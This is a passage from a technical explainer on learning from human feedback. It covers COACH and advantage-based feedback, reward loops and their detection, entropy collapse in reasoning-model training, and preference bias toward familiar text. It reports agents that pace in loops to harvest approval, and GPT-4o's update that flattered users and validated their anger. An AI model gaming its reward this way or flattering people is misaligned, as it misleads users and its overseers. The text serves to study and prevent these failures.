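Their alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, doesn't change the reward. Advice influences only the choice of actions, with a weight that fades over time. Under its stated conditions, the agent learns the best policy even from misleading advice. This agrees with Knox and Stone's experiments on mountain car and the cart, where a trainer's model helped most when it influenced the choice of actions without changing the action values.

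### Treating approval as a comparison

An agent that receives only human feedback has no programmed reward to protect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that it should treat a signal as a comparison between the action it has just taken and its usual behaviour. This quantity is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average action value in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent normally does there and negative if it is worse.

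Suppose in one corridor cell a step right is worth 1 and a step left is worth -0.5. The trainer's signals should then change as the agent improves.

| How often the agent goes right | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 0.15 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.5 |

Praise for a behaviour fades to zero as the agent settles into it, because the praise is measured against what the agent usually does. If the agent always goes right, V equals the value of going right, so subtracting V leaves zero. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, the advantages in a state always add up to zero. If the agent goes right 90% of the time, for instance, 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 1.35 = 0. The agent therefore can't keep collecting surplus approval by repeating a settled behaviour, even if that behaviour is a loop.

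The same trainer may also praise an action at first and criticise it later. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle action's advantage is about -5. Praising an improvement and then raising the standard is a common technique in animal training, but it would disrupt learning in an agent designed to treat the reward for an action as fixed.

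### How COACH uses a signal

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for such trainers called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In its basic form, it changes the policy directly after each signal f:

θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action. The gradient, ∇log π(a | s), is the direction of change in θ that makes this action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. Many standard algorithms use the same rule with a learned estimate of the advantage, which COACH replaces with the trainer's signal.

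Suppose the corridor agent uses softmax, both scores in cell 2 are zero and α = 0.2. A +1 for going right raises the score for right by 0.1 and lowers the score for left by 0.1, so the probability of going right rises from 50% to 55%. When the agent already goes right 95% of the time, the same +1 changes each score by only 0.01. The basic rule doesn't keep a running total of expected approval, so the agent can't increase one by pacing.

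For use with real robots, COACH also keeps a fading record of earlier choices, called an *eligibility trace*, so that one signal can affect several of them. The faster the record fades, the fewer earlier choices a signal affects, which matters when trainers don't behave as the theory assumes.

### Do people give feedback this way?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's recent behaviour. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They learned in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog went around them by a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

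The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for its first step on a scale from -50 to +50. The step received an average of +9.8 (median +24) when the dog had been bad in the first two rounds, -18.3 when it had been alright, and -10.8 when it had been good. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

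The same step can therefore earn praise or criticism depending on what came before. The results fit the exact formula less well. A dog that had already taken the alright route twice was repeating its usual behaviour, so the advantage of its step should have been about zero, but people gave it an average of -18.3, the lowest of the three. They may have been comparing the dog with the good behaviour they had seen before training, or may have run out of patience.

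People are also slow to withdraw praise. In Ho and colleagues' work, teachers still rewarded correct steps after their dog had performed perfectly for seven days, and their praise for the live learners barely declined. Treating feedback as advantage describes trainers who adjust their standards better than it describes people in general.

With the basic rule, a trainer who keeps praising a correct move does little harm, because the agent only becomes more certain of it. Praising everything is a bigger problem. Each action then becomes more likely whenever the agent takes it, so the agent tends to settle on whatever it happened to do often.

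### COACH on a robot and in Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or -1 with a game controller. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder.

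The ordinary signals used a trace that lost half its strength in under half a second. The +4 signal used one that kept over 80% of its strength after a minute, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once. To teach the robot to approach the cylinder, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

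TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated one cause. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

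TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single +1 lowered that prediction. It fell below the prediction for moving forward, and the agent changed its behaviour after being praised. This is a serious weakness when trainers praise less as the agent improves. COACH avoids it because any positive signal makes the chosen action more likely. But the robot's trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the kind of feedback COACH was built for, so we can't infer from the comparison how the two methods would do with ordinary users.

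*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to an agent that learns from images of the game Minecraft. Before training, this version, Deep COACH, learned to compress 10,000 images from the game, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust a small network on top. In 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals per task, the agent learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. Again, the trainers were two of the authors, and they slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

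Arumugam and colleagues point out that the patrol is hard to teach with ordinary rewards. An agent that earned points at each corner and lost points for crossing the room would stay in one corner and keep collecting points. Deep COACH went round the room clockwise, with occasional lapses that it usually corrected.

A simpler version of COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its choice. To prevent this, Deep COACH adds a term to its update that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, alternated between turning left and turning right during the patrol. It credited each signal to a period of up to two seconds, and the periods for successive signals overlapped, so feedback for the two turns got mixed up. An agent can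 therefore get stuck in a loop even if it ignores future reward.

### When the trainer means something else

COACH's theory assumes that the trainer's signals are advantages, but a trainer may mean something else by them. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for a step, a 1 or 0 for whether the step matches the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

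Their main criticism is that COACH leaves out the discount factor, γ. In one of their examples, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. An agent should go left only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so γ must be above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task's γ is below 0.6. They argue that the same flaw leads to poor policies under right-or-wrong feedback.

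They write in the abstract that COACH can be suboptimal with all three kinds of feedback, but in the section on advantage feedback they write that it should converge, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued. Their criticism is therefore stronger for the first two kinds. Advantage feedback is more robust because the expected advantage of every later step is zero. If the trace credits an early choice with later signals, they add noise but don't push the policy in a wrong direction on average.

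Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH (for "episodic COACH"), starts a new trace in each episode, never lets it fade, and multiplies the signal at step t by γᵗ. They prove that, with all three kinds of feedback, it converges towards a policy that small changes can't improve, though this may not be the best policy overall. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three, while TAMER failed when the feedback was the immediate reward.

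The γᵗ factor weakens late feedback. At γ = 0.9, a signal at the 50th step counts for only about half a percent of one at the start, so a trainer who comments on a mistake near the end of a long episode has almost no effect.

A more serious limitation is that the proof for right-or-wrong feedback doesn't cover tasks that end at a goal. It assumes that an agent following the trainer's policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. In the episodic corridor, the rewards stop at the goal. At γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 4 gets 1 for finishing and 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) = 4.7 for pacing, since every second step is correct. E-COACH maximises this sum, which favours pacing. The designer can restore the assumption by making the task continuing, or the trainer can give −1 instead of 0 for wrong steps.

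### Matching the remedy to the trainer

Myopic learning is the safest choice for a trainer who comments on each move and doesn't track totals. It works even when the signals form positive circuits, and the trainer can correct mistakes one at a time. It suits short tasks and tasks where similar situations call for similar actions, because the trainer doesn't have to comment on too many situations.

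A continuing task suits a trainer who can praise progress all the way to the goal but won't be there when conditions change. The agent must be able to plan over the whole task, and the trainer must avoid praising one step so much that it earns the agent more reward than the rest of the route.

Potentials may suit people who rate places, as 16 of Ho and colleagues' 39 participants seemed to do. If the designer used their feedback as potentials instead of rewards, with 1 for each path tile and 0 for the garden and the house, pacing would no longer earn more than finishing. A programmed reward for entering the house would then determine which behaviour was best. Nobody in these experiments tried this, and the system would first have to recognise that the person was rating places.

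COACH suits an experienced trainer who praises improvement, stops praising a behaviour once it is routine and criticises relapses. A designer can test for this by having the agent repeat a correct move several times. If the praise fades and returns only when the agent does better, the signals resemble advantages. If the praise stays the same, the trainer is probably labelling moves as right or wrong, and a myopic agent or a vote-counting rule such as Advise is a better match.

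## Exploration that stays close to what was praised

An agent with a sound objective can also get stuck if it never learns what other actions are worth. Discounting future reward more heavily stops an agent from circling, but it doesn't help here, because even a fully myopic agent may settle on the first action that earns approval.

### Mild praise can end the search

Suppose the corridor agent can also jump two cells at once. The trainer wants it to reach the goal quickly, so they would give +1 for a jump but only +0.3 for a step to the right. The agent is myopic, its estimates all start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

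In cell 2 the agent chooses between stepping and jumping by coin toss, because the two estimates are equal. If it steps, the +0.3 raises the estimate for stepping to 0.06, at a step size of 0.2. The next two visits raise it to 0.108 and 0.146, and it eventually settles near 0.3. The estimate for jumping stays at 0 because the agent has never jumped, so after the first approval the agent steps every time and the trainer never gives the +1.

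This trap depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the designer subtracted 0.5 from every signal, a step would earn -0.2 and a jump +0.5. After its first step, the agent would value stepping below the jump's starting value of 0, so it would try the jump. In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which policy the agent finds. Since most trainers approve more than they disapprove, the agent will often rate an action they have judged above one that still has its starting value of 0.

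The trainer can get the agent to jump by disapproving of the step. Once the step's estimate has reached 0.3, one -1 lowers it to 0.04 and a second lowers it to about -0.17, so the agent then jumps. But the trainer would first have to suspect that the agent could do better, and then criticise an acceptable move. Random moves can also get the agent to prefer jumping, but slowly. With ε = 0.1, the agent jumps once in 20 choices on average, and it needs two jumps before its estimate for jumping exceeds 0.3.

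### When every action earns praise

An agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly, as COACH does, can narrow its behaviour even when the trainer has no favourite. Suppose it has two actions with a probability of 50% each, and the trainer gives +1 for either. With softmax and a step size of 1, the basic update raises the score of the chosen action by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. The gap between the scores is now 1, so the chosen action has a probability of

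1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

If the agent picks the same action again, the probability of that action rises to 82%, and after ten picks in a row it is 95%. The agent has about a one in three chance of choosing its first action ten times in a row. If it chose by tossing a fair coin each time, the chance would be 1 in 512.

Averaged over many agents, this training favours neither action, because half the agents start with one and half with the other. But each agent drifts towards whatever it happened to do early on. As it drifts, it samples the praised action more often and collects more praise for it, which strengthens the drift.

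The standard correction is to subtract a *baseline* b from each signal f:

θ ← θ + α(f − b)∇log π(a | s)

With b = 1, f − b is zero and both probabilities stay at 50%. Subtracting b removes the push towards whichever action the agent happened to choose. It doesn't change the average direction of learning, because the gradient term averages to zero over the agent's own choices.

Subtracting a baseline can also make mild praise lower an action's probability. Without a baseline, a first approval of +0.3 for stepping raises its probability from 50% to 57%, even though a jump would earn +1. With a baseline of 0.65, the average of the two signals, the same +0.3 counts as -0.35 and lowers the probability to 41%. A trainer whose signals are true advantages has already subtracted the baseline. With other trainers, the agent has to estimate it, and an estimate that starts at 0 does little during the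 first few signals to keep mild praise from reinforcing the worse action.

### A planner that favours nearby cells

Knox and Stone observed a similar narrowing with live trainers when they gave their grid robot a weaker planner. It simulated sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updated only the values along them, whereas the original planner updated every cell. The weaker planner chose its sequences using a search method that had worked well in programs for the board game Go.

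Nearby cells therefore received far more updates than distant ones. Many standard algorithms share this *local bias*, which is usually useful because an agent has little need for accurate values in places it will never visit.

Both planners ran on the continuing version of the task at γ = 0.99, where full planning had already succeeded. The median number of steps before a robot first reached the water was 70 with full planning (22 trainers) and 250 with local planning (19 trainers). Sessions lasted at most 450 steps, so the typical trainer with a local planner waited more than half the maximum session length for the robot's first success. Robots with the full planner were also much more likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.0001).

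Knox and Stone suspect that approval and local bias strengthen each other. All values start at 0, and the reward is mostly positive, so it raises the values of the cells the planner updates. Those cells then have higher values than the rest, so the robot stays near them and the planner updates them again.

The comparison can be very misleading in a corridor too long for the planner to cover. With the usual signals of +1 and -0.5 at γ = 0.99, pacing between cells 2 and 3 is worth 24.6 to an agent in cell 3. Suppose the planner has computed this value but has never updated cell 4 from its initial value of 0. Going right then seems to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the agent turns back. If the task is continuing, going right all the way is worth 100.

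The local planner also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per step compared with 4,800 for the full planner. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much of the difference. Each cell offers four moves, so looking one move further multiplies the number of sequences by four. Eight times as many updates would therefore extend an exhaustive search by only about one and a half moves, while the shortest route to the water takes 19 moves, a length with about 275 billion possible sequences.

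They also replayed four recorded sessions through both planners, stopping each one when the reward model first implied the best route to the water. Even at that point, the local planner had often never updated the cells far from the robot's path, so their values remained at 0. These four sessions illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it caused a failure.

In live training, the trainer also can't comment on what the robot does in the cells near the water unless the robot visits them, as Knox and Stone point out. The robot would have to reach the water to learn the predictions that might lead it there. More signals in the cells the robot has already visited can't fix this.

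Their second test of local bias reduces this obstacle. They reused the 19 trainers' models from the mountain car task, which came from whole trips to the top of the hill, and had a new agent learn from them in a continuing version, making some random moves. At γ = 0.3 and above, it needed fewer steps per trip than in the episodic version, about 5 fewer at γ = 0.3 and 153 fewer at γ = 0.99. But performance still declined above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9, so a lack of feedback from the trainer is probably only part of the problem.

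Making the task continuing didn't clearly help the local planner on the grid either. Its results were similar in the episodic version, which had 18 trainers, and no comparison came close to significance. Good behaviour may have lasted better in the continuing version, where 4 of the 11 robots that completed a perfect trip early on later relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.09).

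Starting the estimates high could encourage exploration by making unvisited cells look attractive, but Knox and Stone expected so much wandering to frustrate and confuse the trainer.

### When the weaker planner does better

A planner that misses distant rewards will also miss some loops. Knox and Stone also compared the two planners on the episodic and continuing versions of the grid with the pit.

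In the episodic version, robots with the local planner were more likely to reach the water ten times than robots with the full planner (p = 0.0365, with 14 and 16 trainers). Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner was less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's rewards.

This is weak evidence on its own. The local planner's advantage in the number of completed trips was only marginal (p = 0.0615), and the planners didn't differ significantly in how soon they first reached the water. The p-value of 0.0365 would not be significant after correcting for three measures. The explanation is plausible mainly because Ho and colleagues also found that maximisers that planned ahead did worse than ones that learned by trial and error.

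In the continuing version, where circling was less attractive, the full planner again did better. Robots using it reached the water sooner (p = 0.0257), although the difference in reaching it ten times was not significant. Weakening the planner to avoid loops would therefore reduce performance once the objective is right.

The local planner also did better overall with the pit than without it. Knox and Stone think the pit may have acted as a halfway point, because a robot heading there would get experience and feedback in cells closer to the water. They are cautious about this because they ran the two experiments at different times with different people.

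### One reward for a finished answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. During training on human preferences, the reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete.

The corridor's loop doesn't arise in the same form here. The text grows with every token, so the model can't return to an earlier state within an answer, and it receives no approval along the way. A designer could reintroduce the loop by rewarding an agent at each stage of a long job, such as a software task in which it can undo changes and make them again.

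The range of answers a model produces can narrow even without a loop or a series of rewards. If the model samples several answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, it will produce the others less often. The next round of judgments then covers a smaller range of answers.

Researchers usually measure the range of choices by the *entropy* of the policy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. At 73% and 27% the entropy is 0.58, and at 95% and 5% it is about 0.2. An entropy of 0 means that the model always picks the same token.

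A model that has learned something should be more certain, so falling entropy isn't a fault in itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a healthy distribution as peaked but still giving alternatives some chance. In its account, training reinforces the answers that score well, which concentrates the distribution and reduces exploration, so the next update concentrates it further. A search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. In natural-log units, that is like the likelier of two tokens going from a probability of 95% to nearly 99%.

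### Falling entropy under automatically checked reward

The best measurements of this process come from models that learn mathematics and programming. A program checks whether the final answer is right, so these experiments show how maximising a reward affects exploration, but they don't measure the effect of human approval.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models from four families, trained with three algorithms. Entropy dropped almost immediately and kept falling towards zero. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

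A simple curve fits the relationship between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a eᴴ + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve. When H reaches 0, R is b − a, which is the predicted ceiling for further training of the same kind. The curve also fits the reported percentages well. For starting entropies between 0.2 and 0.5, a 73% fall in entropy corresponds to 75 to 78% of the total gain.

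These experiments had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Training on human preferences often includes one, which limits how far the probabilities can shift, so the collapse may not happen at the same speed there.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't prevent this narrowing either. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. With the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, A and B have the same advantage, +0.3.

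The average update to each option's score is its probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, that is +0.18 for A, +0.03 for B and -0.21 for a wrong answer. After the update, A rises from 60% to about 67% and wrong answers drop to 23%. B slips from 10% to 9.7%, although it is correct and its advantage is positive, because its score rises less than A's. Its score rises less because the model chooses B less often. If B were the start of a method that also solves harder problems, the model would become less likely to use that method even as its accuracy improved.

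*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that tokens with positive advantage are the main source of the collapse. Changing the weight of those tokens in the update controlled entropy and improved performance. Entropy also depended on the variety of the training data and on some technical settings, including the limit on how much one update can change a probability.

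Whether the lost variety limits what a model learns is harder to show. Within a run, performance rises as entropy falls, but in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs with lower entropy throughout training ended with lower accuracy. Both results can hold if learning uses up entropy and models that use it up too quickly stop improving early.

An experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) supports this reading. The developers compared two strengths of a training term that rewards the model for keeping its entropy up. The stronger one prevented more of the collapse and gave better test results. Because the developers changed the strength themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation, though it came from two preliminary runs.

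Average entropy can also hide where the variety lies. According to *R^3* (2026), earlier work found that a few uncertain "forking tokens" disproportionately influence how varied a model's reasoning is. The preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a sentence, so a model may still vary its phrasing after it has stopped varying its method.

*PRISM* (2026) describes the final stage, in which the sampled answers are all variants of one solution. The reward then applies only to those variants, and improvement stalls. Even a perfectly accurate judge can't help, because the better answer is never sampled. Knox and Stone's trainers had the same problem with a robot that stayed away from the water.

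### How human preference favours familiar text

The evidence on training with human preferences mostly concerns the variety of finished answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. Afterwards, all of a model's answers had the same meaning on 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test.

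Less varied answers on TruthfulQA can be desirable, because it tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, and models should agree on a true answer. DPO can also train on a fixed set of pairs, in which case the model does no exploring during training. The narrower output still matters for exploration if developers then collect new judgments on what the model writes.

People's tastes are one likely cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and find statements more convincing when they are easy to process. They measure a text's familiarity by the probability assigned to it by a base model, which has not yet been trained on human feedback.

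*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher probability under the base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated weight on familiarity was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

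Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, so a rater who prefers it isn't necessarily biased towards familiarity. The test shows that human raters favour probable text in a way that correctness doesn't explain, but it can't determine how much of that preference is a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues derive what this push does to a trained model. Write λ for the weight on familiarity, so that the reward is

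r = r_true + λ log π₀

where r_true is the actual usefulness of the answer and π₀ its probability under the original model. Training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the original model. The known solution makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/κ). Substituting the reward gives

π ∝ π₀^(1 + λ/κ) × exp(r_true/κ)

If λ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which favours answers that were already probable. Suppose the original model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If λ equals κ, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%. If λ is four times κ, the share rises to 88%. The measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token.

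In this derivation, even a perfect optimiser with a perfect model of its raters would narrow its output, so narrowing doesn't require poor exploration. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with explanations based on the algorithm, such as the use of a single reward model for people with different tastes. Both explanations can be true, and the formula itself combines the raters' preference, λ, with the designer's choice of κ.

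The model can still produce much of the variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with their probabilities, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request for one. This recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity. But someone who makes an ordinary request still sees the favoured answer and can rate only that one.

Many developers now use language models instead of people as judges, which could make the narrowing worse if the judges came to favour their own predictable style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges. A judge can still have that preference before post-training, and other studies have found that model judges favour text they can easily predict.

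### Two habits that reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

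User approval was therefore likely one of several contributors, though OpenAI called this an early assessment. The company didn't separate the contributors' effects or publish a run without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much difference the signal made.

The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures that included thumbs ratings. If approval is part of the reward, higher approval shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, but not that its answers improved. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the positive user signals.

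Like praise in the corridor, a thumbs rating applies only to the behavior that was shown. A user who approves of a flattering answer has usually not seen the candid answer the model could have given, so the rating shows only that the flattering one was acceptable. In the same way, +0.3 for a step contains no information about the jump. A side-by-side comparison would help, but only if the model still produced a candid answer to compare.

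The other case is a verbal habit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later investigation found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common there as elsewhere.

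The investigators compared training answers with and without the creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher. This links the habit to a specific reward much more directly than anything in the sycophancy account. But OpenAI designed that reward to encourage a playful style and doesn't describe it as user approval. The habit came to light because users complained that the model was oddly familiar.

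The habit also spread beyond the setting where it earned reward. As mentions of goblins became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI infers that the model had transferred the style. Some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning, so training could reinforce the habit without the original reward. The fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

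OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than its predecessor, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins.

### Repetition with other causes

When a chatbot writes the same sentence over and over within an answer, the cause is often how the software selects tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, a repeated phrase can make another repetition more probable. This can happen in a model that has never received a reward, even though the repetition may look like the corridor agent pacing between two cells.

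High probability is a poor guide to good writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites findings that human text is not the most probable text under a model, and that the quality of generated text falls at both very high and very low probability. Sampling more randomly can break up a repeated sentence, but it doesn't reliably bring back lost ideas. In the studies the paper cites, it had a weak effect on how novel the text seemed and a stronger effect on how incoherent it was.

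A developer who wants to attribute a habit to reward needs to compare the model before and after reward training, and to check whether the reward scores otherwise similar answers higher when they show the habit. OpenAI made the second comparison for the goblins. For GPT-4o's flattery, it said that user ratings plausibly contributed, but did not report that kind of comparison. When a model repeats a sentence word for word, the first test is instead to keep the model the same and change how the software picks each token.

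## Detecting a loop and breaking it, and what that costs in learning speed

A positive circuit depends only on the rewards and the layout of the task, so a designer can look for one without running the agent. The human reward model and a map of where each action leads form a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the next state, labelled with its predicted human reward. The designer then checks whether the labels along any closed path add up to more than zero.

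### Searching the reward model for a loop

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding the routes with the lowest total weight through a graph, solves this problem. Because the algorithm minimizes weight, the designer reverses the sign of each reward and uses the result as the weight of that step. With the usual signals of +1 and -0.5, a step right in the corridor has a weight of -1 and a step left has a weight of 0.5. A loop that earns net reward then has a negative total weight, so each lap lowers the total weight of the route.

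The algorithm starts in cell 1 with a cost of 0. In each round, it uses the costs from the previous round to check whether following any arrow gives a lower-cost path to a cell.

| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | no route yet | no route yet | no route yet |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | no route yet | no route yet |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | no route yet |
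| 4 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4 |

A route through five cells that never visits the same cell twice has at most four steps, so after round 4 the cost of reaching a cell can fall only if the route includes a loop with a negative cost. In round 5, the cost of reaching cell 2 falls from -1.5 to -2, so the corridor contains such a loop. One route with this new cost goes right three times and then left twice, and the designer can find the loop by tracing the route back until a cell repeats. If the trainer gave -1 for a step back instead, the costs after round 4 would be 0, -1, -2, -3 and -4, and round 5 would not change them.

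The search takes little computation in a small task. A grid with 30 states and 4 actions, like the one Knox and Stone used, has at most 120 arrows, so 30 rounds take at most 3,600 comparisons. Their robot's planner made 4,800 updates during each step, so a designer could repeat the search after every step with less computation than the planning uses.

In a continuing task, the lap that the trainer wants is itself a positive circuit, so the designer has to subtract that lap's average reward per step from every arrow before searching for positive circuits. Any circuit that is still positive yields more reward per step than the lap. In the example where the step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns +5, a full lap averages 2 points per step. After the subtraction, the two steps of pacing between these cells are worth +3 and -2.5. Their total is +0.5, so the agent can earn more by pacing than by completing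 laps.

The method needs discrete states and predictable moves. A designer could divide the mountain car's positions and speeds into a 40-by-40 grid. With three actions, the search would take about 7.7 million comparisons, which is still quick for a computer. But the car can cross the same square at slightly different speeds and end up in different places, so the search might report a loop that the car can't drive, or miss one that it can. For a robot with a camera, nobody can list the states.

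A positive result also doesn't mean the agent will loop, because the search ignores the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the corridor agent reaches the goal even though the circuit exists. To check a particular agent, the designer can compute its policy and follow it on the map from the start. With 30 states and predictable moves, 30 steps are enough. By then the agent has either reached the goal or returned to an earlier state, and a fixed policy will repeat the same path from there.

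### Signs that appear during training

Without a map, the designer has to rely on the agent's behaviour. The most direct sign of a loop is that the agent keeps returning to the same states and gets no closer to the goal. Early in training, this sign gives many false alarms. A corridor agent that moves by coin toss needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal, and it spends eight of them in cell 1 and six in cell 2. Some tasks also require the agent to return to earlier states. The mountain car has to rock back and forth, and a robot on patrol should return to every corner.

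In a continuous task, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, so the designer must decide how close counts as a return. The check misses loops if this limit is too strict and flags ordinary movement as a loop if it is too loose.

A more specific sign of a loop is that the agent collects more human reward while its task performance falls. In Knox and Stone's mountain car experiment, performance appeared to fall roughly in proportion to the rise in reward from one discount factor below 1 to the next, although they judged this by eye.

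Random exploration can also raise reward while performance falls, even if the agent has not learned to loop. A corridor agent that walks straight to the goal collects 4 points in 4 steps. If the designer increases exploration until the agent chooses each move by coin toss, it takes 20 steps on average, half of them in each direction, and collects 10 − 5 = 5 points. Moving the start further from the goal would also raise both the number of steps and the reward. To check for a learned loop, the designer can switch off random moves and keep the task the same for a few episodes, because an agent that has learned to loop will keep circling.

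This comparison requires a measure of task performance that doesn't depend on the trainer's approval. In a grid, the number of steps to the goal is enough. A chatbot has no such simple measure, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery. Saving copies of the policy while it still works also helps, because an agent can perform well for a while before it starts circling.

None of these signs shows that exploration has narrowed. For example, an agent that always steps and never jumps reaches the goal without revisiting any cell. To notice that it never jumps, the designer needs to count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A count of zero shows that the agent's estimate for that action rests on no experience, though it doesn't prove that the action is better.

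### Undoing a move after disapproval

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) concluded from their study of trainers that a learner should respond to errors, accept guidance as well as feedback, and make its own state visible. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal build on their earlier finding that people use praise and disapproval differently, which suggests that a learner should also react to them differently. The undo response does this by returning the robot to its previous state after disapproval.

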